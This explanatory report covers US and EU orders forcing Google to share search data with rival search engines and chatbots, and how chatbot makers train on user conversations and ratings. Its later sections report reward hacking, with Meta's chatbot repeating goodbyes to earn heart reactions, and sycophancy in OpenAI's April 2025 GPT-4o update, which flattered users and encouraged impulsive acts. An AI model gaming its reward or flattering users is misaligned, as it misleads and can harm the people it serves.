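These figures are from December 2024 and March 2025, and popularity partly reflects ChatGPT's head start. The plaintiffs also had to prove their case, so missing evidence counted against them. Google's search team does train Gemini models further for use in search, and Mehta left open whether some search data goes into this training. The finding counts strongly against the claim that Google's search logs had given it a decisive lead in chatbots, but it doesn't show that search data is useless to an AI model.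 The finding also concerns records of searches, not the conversations and ratings that a chatbot collects from its own users, of which OpenAI had many more than Google.

### Why AI firms can still receive search data

Mehta included AI firms among those that could receive search data, despite the finding on Gemini, because chatbots compete with search engines for many of the same questions and he wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI. Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's US searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it began placing AI-written answers above its results.

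Many chatbots look up web pages before they answer, a method called grounding, which lets them use information published after their training ended. Grounding requires a search index, and a chatbot maker's index has as much trouble with rare questions as any other. Google's list of pages and its click records could therefore help OpenAI with grounding even if neither would improve ChatGPT's general abilities.

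Google argued that AI products lay outside the markets in the case. Mehta pointed to the earlier Microsoft litigation, in which the courts extended remedies to new technologies that could do a similar job to the original ones. He covered only AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics from public information. This excludes an AI feature that only sorts photographs, for example. He also changed the test for Qualified Competitors to allow for companies that plan to compete "in or with" the search markets, so a chatbot maker without its own search engine can qualify.

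An AI firm can use the click data to improve its algorithms, but only for a product meant to compete in these markets. It cannot train its language models on the search results it gets from Google through syndication.

### Syndication and Brave's objection

In syndication, one search engine supplies its results to another firm, which shows them to its own users. A new search engine may take years to build a good index, and people who get poor answers in its first week may never return. The judgment lets a Qualified Competitor send a query to Google, receive ranked results immediately and show them in its own design. The competitor can also carry Google's text advertisements and receive part of the revenue, which gives a new firm some income from the start.

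The plaintiffs had asked Mehta to order Google to supply results at no more than marginal cost for ten years. The most effective criticism came from Brave, a small US firm with its own browser and search engine. Brave says it is the only US company besides Google and Microsoft to have built an index that can produce all of its own results. It argued that very cheap results would attract "white label" search engines, which would put a new name on Google's answers and have no reason to build anything. Brave, which like Microsoft sells search results to other firms, also said that no independent engine could match Google's marginal cost and still cover its own costs, so the remedy would discourage the firms that had already built an alternative.

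Brave was protecting its own income, but Mehta found the argument compelling. He required Google to offer terms no worse than those it offers other syndication customers, so a competitor still has a reason to replace the results it buys from Google with its own. He also cut the licence to five years. A firm that signs late in the six-year judgment still gets the full five years, because otherwise Google could have gained by delaying negotiations.

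In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for no more than 40% of its annual US queries. The limit then falls each year at a rate the court will set. Witnesses said that a new firm could learn to answer 80% of queries fairly quickly, which suggested a limit of 20%. Mehta doubled it because the evidence did not show how rare a query must be to count as long-tail.

Allcott and colleagues found that 38.7% of Bing searches were for queries made fewer than 100 times a year, so the first-year limit of 40% would be just enough to cover all such searches on a similar engine. Cliqz did badly on groups of queries that made up 74% of its traffic. An engine in its position could send Google only a little over half of those searches in the first year, and fewer each year after that. The firms that most need Google's results may therefore reach the limit first.

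Other rules are meant to keep syndication a temporary aid to competitors. A competitor may not resell Google's results to another search engine, collect them to build its own index, or send computer-generated queries to study the answers. It has considerable freedom, though, in how it presents the results. Google's usual contracts can require a "Powered by Google" label or forbid reordering the results, but Mehta limited Google to the least restrictive terms in its existing contracts, partly so that an AI firm could put the information into a written answer instead of showing a page of links.

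Google later used Brave's argument to attack the price rule. It said some customers pay low rates for results, sometimes below marginal cost, because Google expects to earn money from the advertisements they also carry. Google argued that a competitor could demand the same low rate without taking the advertisements. Mehta thought this unlikely, since search engines depend on advertising revenue. His reasoning is weaker for a chatbot funded by subscriptions, which may want Google's results but not its advertisements.

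### Would sharing weaken investment?

Google's economic expert, Kevin Murphy, testified that regular disclosures for up to ten years would give the company less reason to innovate, because it could not keep all the returns on its investment. This objection was a key reason an appeals court declined in 2004 to make Microsoft disclose more of its technology. Tasneem Chipty, the plaintiffs' expert, predicted the opposite. She argued that as competitors improved, Google would have to improve too, even if it later had to disclose some of the gains.

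Mehta mostly agreed with Chipty. He reasoned that Google would still earn its money from search advertising and that competition in AI would force it to keep investing. He also reduced the risk by leaving out Google's ranking technology and limiting the deliveries. His point about AI rests on conditions in 2025, which could change during the six-year judgment. And if AI competition is already strong enough to keep Google investing, it is unclear how much help rivals need.

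Economic theory gives Chipty some support. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, innovation nearly stops once a market has tipped, and sharing user data removes the cost advantage that makes it tip. But firms in their model share data in every period, whereas Google may have to deliver its logs only twice. The order is therefore less likely to produce either the benefits they describe or the damage Murphy feared.

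The damage also depends on how much the data helps rivals. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing all of Google's click-and-query data would leave Google's share of US desktop searches unchanged. If they are right, sharing with Microsoft would barely reduce Google's return on investment. A small engine could gain more, because it starts with much less data. Google would then have more to lose, but it would also face a stronger competitor.

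Each record in the logs shows which results Google displayed as well as what people clicked. A competitor could therefore train a model to imitate Google's choices and benefit from its engineering without seeing its algorithms. This makes the line between user data and Google's designs less clear than Judge Mehta suggests when he treats the logs as raw user data that reveals none of those designs. How closely a competitor could imitate Google depends on how much detail remains after the data is altered to protect privacy.

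Competitors may also invest less if they can rely on Google. Chipty accepted that some might take advantage of Google's work, but she expected most to invest, because a copy of Google would have trouble attracting users or winning a place on phones. The judgment also pushes competitors to invest through the price of syndication, the falling limit on it and the annual check on each firm's plans. Brave's history suggests that five years can be enough to become independent, since it began answering searches entirely from its own index within about two years. Neither expert could point to a search market where a court had tried this combination of measures.

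### What is in force, and the appeals

By its terms, the judgment took effect in early February 2026, 60 days after 5 December 2025, and runs for six years. A firm must be certified before it can receive any data, and user data can be shared only once the privacy safeguards are also in place.

Disputes over certification continued. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), dated 29 May, Mehta decided how much Google could see of the confidential material behind a recommendation to certify a competitor. Google wanted its outside lawyers to receive applicants' business plans automatically. The second group of states wanted to keep the plans from everyone connected with Google unless Mehta reviewed them and ordered their release. Mehta adopted the Justice Department's compromise, which gives Google access only if it believes in good faith that it needs the material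 to decide whether to object. He feared that wider access would discourage firms from speaking openly to the Technical Committee.

The order names no certified firm and mentions no stay, which would suspend the judgment during the appeals. As of early December 2026, it remains unconfirmed whether a court has since granted a stay, whether any competitor has been certified, and whether Google has shared any data. The parties were still arguing about details in the autumn. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google complained the Justice Department and the states were seeking measures beyond the remedies decision.

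The appeals are before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The enforcers defend the ruling but want the court to reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states apply the "fruits" argument to money, warning that Google can use its past gains to pay for future default status.

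According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the court agreed. If Google overturns the monopoly ruling, the legal basis for sharing its data disappears. If the states win a ban on payments, competitors may find it easier to become the default on some phones and browsers, which would give them new data of their own every day.

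## The EU order to share search data with rival engines and AI chatbots

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), passed in 2022, sets duties for the largest digital platforms, known as gatekeepers, whether or not a court has found that they broke the law. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to share its "ranking, query, click and view data" with other search engines on request. The gatekeeper must offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and must first anonymise personal data about the people who searched. Google runs the only search engine the EU has designated so far, and it has had to comply since 7 March 2024. The duty lasts as long as the designation, whereas the US judgment expires after six years.

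The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, discussed compliance with Google for two years before opening formal proceedings (case DMA.100209) in January 2026. Its decision of 16 July 2026 details what Google must do. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), such a decision is legally binding, but it does not rule on whether Google had complied before, so it carries no fine.

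### The files Google offered first

Google opened its European Search Dataset Licensing Program the day before the duty took effect. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes the programme, drawing on the Commission's full reasoning. Each quarter Google released a file of around 30 billion rows covering the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Each row paired a query with one result and gave the country, device type, the result's average position, and how often people saw and clicked it. A buyer could learn that people in Ireland had clicked on a page 400 times, but not whether they stayed there or soon returned to try another.

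The files were also old. Google released each one a quarter after the period it covered, so the searches in it were about three to six months old, with an average of 4.5 months. On fast-changing subjects, much of the information would have been out of date by the time a buyer received it.

To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It then gave a result's figures for a country and device type only if at least five signed-in users had seen the result in that country on that type of device.

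The 30-user rule removed most rare queries because people word unusual requests in many different ways. Suppose 60 people search for the same obscure form using 12 wordings, with five people using each. No wording reaches 30 users, so the rule removes all 60 searches, although together they would show quite well which page people wanted.

The Commission found that Google's method removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries. *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (Rijo, 2026) cites an outside estimate that the files left out more than 99% of distinct queries but only about 42% of all searches. These two shares differ because a few popular queries account for most searches. The files therefore covered the common queries, for which Cliqz had nearly matched Google with its own data, and left out the rare ones, for which it had done badly. Google also refused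 to supply AI chatbots. The Commission reports no meaningful uptake.

### What Google must now supply

The new rules start from the principle that Google should anonymise and share the data it collects and uses to improve its own search engine. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (Alphabet is Google's parent company) lists among the data to share queries, their language, the type of device, the results people saw, the position of each result and what people did with them. Competitors get individual search records instead of totals, but they do not get Google's algorithms.

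| | Google's earlier programme | The 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the data | Totals for each query and result | Individual search records |
| Age on arrival | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Location | Country | Region, if enough people share it |
| Test for rare queries | 30 users typed the same query | 50 users searched for each word or name in it |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |
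| Basis of the price | Value of the data | Google's cost of sharing |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they search the web |

Rijo describes the new supply as daily records. Google must deliver them as quickly as it gets them for its own use, as far as technically feasible, but no sooner than seven days after the search. This is much closer to a continuous stream than the occasional batches under the US judgment, but during the first week of a news event, competitors will still have only their own users' clicks to learn from.

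The price covers what Google spends on preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. Google can charge an extra margin only in exceptional cases, such as when a recipient's search engine is large enough to count as a gatekeeper, and never to small or medium-sized firms. Recipients split the recurring shared costs equally each year, so each pays less if more join.

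### Which search engines and chatbots qualify

An applicant must run a search service in the EU as a genuine business, with an average of at least 50,000 monthly users there over the past year. It must also have offered search in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Under the Commission's wording, a three-year-old firm that added search last year meets neither of these last two conditions. Google may reject firms that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a foreign country that poses a serious security or data protection risk.

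Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary on the measures, objects that technically excellent newcomers without much capital will get nothing. It also argues that public authorities should judge foreign control, because they have access to intelligence that Google lacks. The user requirement also means that a new search engine must attract 50,000 people before it can obtain the data that might have made it good enough to attract them. The US judgment is more generous on this point, since a potential entrant can qualify.

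AI chatbots qualify if they can find and summarise information from the web. They may use the data only to improve this search function, which supplies the pages they base their answers on. They may not use it to train a general-purpose AI model, profile consumers or systematically copy Google's results.

### The anonymisation filters

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer who blogs as Ted, helped the Commission design the filters as a paid adviser. Ted, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, describes five steps, which Google must apply in this order:

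1. Google removes user names, internet addresses, exact times and other details that could link one person's searches. This turns a set of personal histories into a "haystack" of separate queries.
2. Software picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items in each query, and then every single word. If fewer than 50 people searched for any one of these in the past year, Google deletes the record.
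3. Google deletes queries that are longer than 95% of those in the same language. In English the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
4. Google replaces the user's location with a region, usually of 150,000 to 800,000 people, and the exact device with "desktop", "mobile" or "tablet". At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the same region, device type and language. If fewer do, Google gives only the country, and if there are still too few, it deletes the record.
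5. Google joins up to three searches by the same person when one led directly to the next, for example when someone added words to a query that was too vague.

The first step guards against what happened in 2006, when the internet company AOL published search logs without names and journalists identified some of the users by reading their searches in sequence. The word filter is meant to catch secrets such as passport numbers and parcel-tracking codes, and the length filter catches private documents that people paste into the search box by accident.

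The 1,000 people in the fourth step only have to share a region, a device type and a language; their queries can differ. The grouping is meant to stop anyone from using these details to pick out one person's searches. The European Commission says 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

### A common and a rare query

Suppose 20,000 signed-in users in Ireland type "weather cork tomorrow" in a year. Under the earlier programme, this query easily passed the 30-user test, and a buyer received the number of clicks on each result for the whole country. The query also passes every filter under the new rules, because it is short, its words are common, and far more than 1,000 people around Cork search in English on a phone. A competitor now receives separate, more detailed records, but they probably won't improve its results much for such a common query.

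Suppose four people type "quiet beach near cork with rock pools". The earlier programme would have left this query out because fewer than 30 people typed it. The new word filter lets it through because at least 50 people have used each of its words in some search, and at 37 characters it is short enough. If all four people searched in English on phones near Cork, the competitor receives four records showing which results each person saw and chose. If one of them had first searched for "quiet beach near cork" and then added the last three words in the search box on the results page, the competitor would also see that the shorter query had not been enough.

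A small change to a search can remove its record. If one of the four had named a cove that only 20 people searched for that year, Google would delete that search. It would also delete searches containing rare part numbers, the names of tiny villages or unusual spelling mistakes, which are among the queries that small search engines find hardest. A search in Latvian on a tablet near Cork might lose its region, or be deleted, if fewer than 1,000 people in Ireland used the same language and device type.

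The new filters therefore keep unusual combinations of ordinary words much better than they keep unusual words. They also remove almost all information about each person's earlier searches, and Schaefer and Sapi's study of Yahoo suggests that this is a real loss.

It may be possible to keep more of the data. *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a method whose steps include replacing identities, rounding times to the nearest day and filtering out known personal information. It removed fewer than 5% of distinct queries in a sample from the search engine DuckDuckGo. The Commission's length limit alone removes about 5% of searches, before counting the word filter and the group test. But DuckDuckGo's queries may differ from Google's, and the people who proposed the method also designed its test.

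### The dispute over privacy

The Commission published a draft of the measures on 16 April 2026 and gave the public about two weeks to comment. Google attacked the draft's privacy protections. The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* reports the company's best-known claim, that someone could reverse the anonymisation within two hours. (Differential privacy is a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a dataset.)

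Google had an interest in keeping the data to itself, but it was not the only critic. Josep Pujol of Brave said in TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative* that the data was "not, in our view, provably anonymous". Brave, which had also opposed cheap syndication in the US case, has a commercial interest too, because it competes with the firms that would receive the data. The academics Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, questioned the draft's reliance on rules of thumb.

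Ted replies that Google ignored the contracts and audits that would bind recipients, used more resources than a recipient realistically would, and mostly did not check whether it had identified the right people. Google tested for the worst cases in the data, while the Commission's advisers asked whether an attacker would be likely to find a chosen person's searches, work out who made a randomly chosen search, or identify many people using simple methods. By the advisers' standard, a few identifiable records are acceptable if other safeguards deal with the remaining risk.

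The query "divorce lawyer for nurse with twin boys in cork" could pass the filters because every word is common and it is under 50 characters, yet a colleague might guess who typed it. The Wolters Kluwer commentary makes the general point that a query made only of common words can still be unique. The rule that lets this query through also lets a competitor learn from searches for beaches with rock pools. A stricter rule, like Google's 30-user test, would protect the nurse but would also remove the beach searches. The Commission's filters do limit the damage, because a colleague who recognised her query would not find her other searches attached to it.

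The legal meaning of "anonymised" is also disputed. The Commission holds that Article 6(11) protects only the person who typed a query. If someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google must hide who searched, but it need not remove Mbappé's name. The data therefore still contain personal information about other people, and recipients must follow the EU's general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), when they handle it. The Wolters Kluwer commentary argues that the GDPR's own standard for anonymisation should apply to the searchers as well, because lawmakers could otherwise weaken a fundamental right whenever they thought another interest important enough.

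The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, commented on the draft in a 5 May letter from its chair, Talus (2026). It accepted the Commission's narrower focus on searchers and welcomed the technical filters, but wanted the text to make clear that the filters must remove most of the risk, with contracts dealing only with what remains. It warned that including chatbots could affect how firms reuse the data and how easily someone could identify a user. It also said its comments were not a general endorsement, and that the same measures might not be enough in other cases.

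Before July, the Commission raised the group size in the fourth step from 50 people to 1,000 and chose larger regions. It also dropped exact times, device identifiers, the web addresses of advertisements and detailed measurements of users' screens. The Commission now states that technical measures play a prominent role, as the board had asked. Before releasing a model trained on the data, AI developers must now check that it does not reproduce records that could identify someone.

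Contracts also require recipients to keep the data in a separate computing environment and delete it after 13 months, and bar them from combining it with other data or trying to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks recipients before they receive any data, again within six months and then every year. These rules make misuse riskier for a firm that wants to keep its access, but they can't undo a leak. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the case sooner if tests show that the anonymisation is failing.

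This evidence does not settle whether the final version is safe enough. Google's two-hour claim was about the draft, so it does not show how easily someone could identify people in the stronger final version. The main defence of the final version comes from an adviser who helped design it.

### Who checks Google

Recipients face regular independent audits, but according to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, no independent auditor has to verify the costs on which Google bases its price. Google must list its costs, and the Commission can reject its calculation and demand a new one. EU telecoms regulators had stronger tools when they set the prices phone companies charge one another for connecting calls. They built their own cost models and made the companies keep separate accounts.

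This weakness matters because Google has little reason to make the scheme work. A firm that licenses a patent usually wants more customers because each one pays, but Google can recover little more than its costs, and every recipient may become a stronger competitor. Google gains more from delay or poor-quality data than from a high price. If the Commission rejects Google's pricing method, the six-month deadline for the final price can slip, and competitors have no right to temporary access in the meantime.

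The Commission has some protection against poor data. Google must submit technical information about its personal-data detectors, which determine what counts as a name or an address and so affect how many queries are removed. Applicants can also test samples before they pay, including a small set of real records and, once they have passed an audit, a larger representative set. They can judge from the samples whether the data would improve their results, but not how many useful records Google has removed.

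### Google's court challenge and the January deadline

On 29 September 2026 Google challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. It also appealed against the Commission's decision on Android from the same day. Google said it would have to share private searches "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). It also argues that users neither knew about the sharing nor consented to it (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*).

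An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, so Google also asked the court for interim measures. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the search order "risks serious harm" to the privacy of European users. The Commission maintains that its safeguards protect users' personal data. Google's strongest argument for a suspension is that the court could later annul the order but could not ensure that every copy of the data was deleted. But a suspension would let Google keep its data advantage during the case, even if it lost.

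As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the court has ruled on the request. Unless the court grants a suspension, Google must start sharing data from January 2027. The first deliveries may come somewhat later, because Google's final price is not due until that month. A competitor must then accept the price and sign a licence, and it must also have passed its first audit. Google then has ten days to give it access.

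## Chat assistants: training on conversations and ratings

The US and EU measures give competitors access to Google's search data, but not to people's conversations with AI chatbots. Each chatbot maker collects conversations from its own users. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. How much a large user base helps a chatbot maker depends on what it can learn from a conversation and how many conversations it needs.

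### What a conversation reveals

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, then asks for a shorter version that mentions two earlier phone calls, and gives that version a thumbs-up. The company now has the request, a draft that fell short, what was wrong with it, and a draft that worked, whereas a search log would contain little more than a query and a click.

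Other signals are harder to interpret. People may ask for a new answer because the first was poor, or because they want to compare two. A chat that ends after one answer may have succeeded or failed. Even the correction about the phone calls is partly misleading, because the chatbot had no information about them when it wrote the first draft.

Knowing which topics users raise is useful to a developer even if no one rates the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than a year earlier, and that the company would make this use a larger part of its safety work.

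### From conversations to training data

OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of data and trains it further on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Conversations can help at both stages.

At the first stage, a conversation can give the model an example to imitate. In the boiler case, the example might be the original request with the two phone calls added, paired with the short second draft. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google has people read some Gemini chats, judge the responses and suggest better ones.

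At the second stage, conversations can train a reward model, which supplies the score by predicting how good a response is. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) built one without any ratings, using WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their logs. A language model read each user's next message and sorted the reaction into one of five levels. The researchers discarded most of the neutral reactions, which left about 186,000 examples at four levels: rejecting the answer (1), correcting an error (2), continuing with interest (3) and expressing satisfaction (4).

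For any new response, the reward model estimates the probability that a user's reaction would be above each of the first three levels, and adds these up:

score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which falls between a correction and continued interest. Peng and colleagues then used these scores to train a chatbot, which improved at mathematics, following instructions and creative writing.

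### What the companies' terms allow

A company can train on conversations only if its terms permit it. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow training on chats from personal accounts, and users can turn it off. The table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and Google's notices.

| | Personal accounts | If the user sends feedback | Business accounts |
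|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | No training unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | Trains on chats if the user's setting allows it | Keeps the feedback for five years | Consumer training terms do not apply |
| Google | Trains on chats while "Keep Activity" is on | May use the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off | No training without permission |

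Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, explains that until August 2025 Anthropic trained on chats with its assistant Claude only if users had opted in. Under its new terms, it may use them unless users opt out. Existing users had to accept or refuse by 8 October to keep using Claude. If they allow training, Anthropic keeps their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. The change suggests that Anthropic expected these conversations to be valuable, although the only consumer chats it had used to build earlier models were those people had chosen to share.

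Contract terms for business customers keep a large amount of use out of training. Google does not even train its models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that business customers give Gemini in Workspace, its office software. A company that sells mainly to businesses therefore gets much less training data than one would expect from its traffic.

### Meta's test with heart reactions

Meta has also trained on conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, whose users can attach a heart to a response they love. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal because its meaning was clear and because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart, using a million responses, 100,000 of which had received one.

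The predictions were accurate enough to help Meta judge a model before releasing it. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 (1 is perfect) with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a model, rewarding all of them for helpfulness and safety. They also rewarded two of the versions for responses likely to get hearts, giving this reward a small weight in one and a larger weight in the other. Meta assigned users to the versions at random and tested each on at least a million prompts.

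| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart, so a 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 responses instead of 100. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 19%.

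The rise in goodbyes is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the larger weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose messages were unclear. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The experiment showed that user reactions can change a chatbot's manner, but did not test whether those reactions make its answers more accurate or keep people using the chatbot.

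It also gives a rough idea of how many responses such work needs. At one heart per thousand responses, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million responses, and the live test required another three million.

| Responses a day | Time to collect 100,000 hearts | Time to collect the test data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 years | 300 days |
| 1 million | 100 days | 3 days |
| 100 million | 1 day | Under an hour |

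A company whose chatbot gives a million responses a day can realistically repeat Meta's method, but one whose chatbot gives 10,000 cannot. If people's taste in conversation changes slowly, the first company's data would still be useful by the time it had collected enough. The largest companies' clearest advantage is that they can test many small changes quickly.

### Learning from what users write next

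A small company can learn much faster from users' messages than from heart reactions. Peng and colleagues found that, of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% criticised the previous answer, 1% praised it and 82% expressed no clear view. At that rate, a company whose chatbot gives 10,000 responses a day would collect 100,000 judgements in about two months if users replied to every response.

The share of messages that contain feedback depends on what researchers count. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, counting rephrased requests and requests for missing information as well. The language model they used to detect feedback found only 36% of it, so a company that relies on automatic detection may miss much of what its users tell it.

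Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on public chats, which outsiders can also use, and compared it with reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. On a difficult test that penalises a preference for style over accuracy, their model was right 69.7% of the time, against 62.8% for the best of the others. On another standard test it scored 86.0%, well below the best result of 95.1%. However, among datasets of equal size, those with ten times as many users produced better reward models.

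This feedback also needs careful cleaning. People often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels where this had happened. Without those corrections, the smaller of their two reward models gave the higher score to a proper refusal in 29% of test cases instead of 90%. Liu and colleagues also found users praising a chatbot for giving in to a "jailbreak", an attempt to get round its safety rules.

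They also tested whether users' complaints add much to what a stronger model can do without them. They gave a stronger model requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. Without seeing the original answer or the complaint, it produced a better answer 81% of the time. When it was given both, its answers beat the ones it had written without them only 48% of the time. An automatic scorer that could see the complaint judged all of these comparisons.

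A better model therefore fixed most of the problems without the feedback. But the original answers came from older, weaker models, so the problems may have been easy to fix. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on the answers that took complaints into account, it improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### How ratings helped to produce a flatterer

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

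The update made several changes, including adding an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' reaction. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

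Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody can tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But more ratings help a model predict what people will like, which may differ from what is good for them. If people tend to reward flattery, more ratings will teach the model to flatter more reliably. Early usage and feedback did help OpenAI see, within two days of completing the release, that something was wrong.

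### Unequal access to Arena's votes

A chatbot maker with few users can also get feedback from outside its own product. Anyone can enter a prompt on the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It ranks models by these votes and shares some of the prompts and votes with the makers, who can use them for training.

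*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data between January 2024 and April 2025, and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Arena showed the leading companies' models more often and retired a larger share of open models. Companies that ran their own models for Arena received every prompt those models were sent, but companies whose models ran elsewhere could often request only 20% of their data. Companies could also test unreleased models privately, and Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

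To measure how useful the Arena data was, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of material, varying the share that came from Arena. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using another AI model as the judge. MMLU, in the last column, is a general test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
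|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first 30% of Arena data added 19 percentage points to the win rate, and the next 40% added only seven. The model's general knowledge did not improve. Arena data therefore made the model better at answering the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, in the way they prefer. Recent prompts are especially useful for this because visitors repeat them. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

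Arena replied that this test used a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that rankings on these prompts have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. But the correlation may be weaker for models trained on Arena data, so the test does not show how far these models would have risen on the real leaderboard. Most of the researchers behind the test worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

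Arena also rejected a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put their share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides are closer than the 8.8% figure suggests. Arena said any company could test unreleased models, and that it showed the best ones more often to give visitors a better experience. This policy could create a small data network effect, since better models would receive more votes to learn from.

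*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposed releasing all the data to everyone. Arena still publishes only part of it. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena shares conversations with the makers of unreleased models "to help them improve their models". It now lists retired models and usually gives public models an equal chance of appearing, with exceptions for new and leading ones.

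Arena also uses its visitors' feedback to sell AI companies and other firms detailed analyses of how models perform. By June 2026 this service was bringing in $100 million a year, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. A new chatbot maker can buy these analyses to learn something about what people prefer before it has many users, though richer competitors can buy them too.

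### Memory and the cost of switching

Assistants also learn from each person's own use, the within-user learning that Hagiu and Wright describe. An assistant with memory stores facts, preferences and past chats, and retrieves the relevant parts before it answers. Someone who has spent a year planning a house renovation with one assistant would have to explain the budget and layout again after switching to another.

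Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, calls memory "the most potent lock-in mechanism so far created" and argues that its value grows faster than the amount stored. He offers no measurements, but suggests testing how long people take to work as well with a new assistant as they did with the old one. The value could also grow more slowly than the amount stored, since a page of notes on someone's job, diet and writing style may provide most of the benefit. Long projects, with hundreds of earlier decisions, are probably harder to move to a new assistant.

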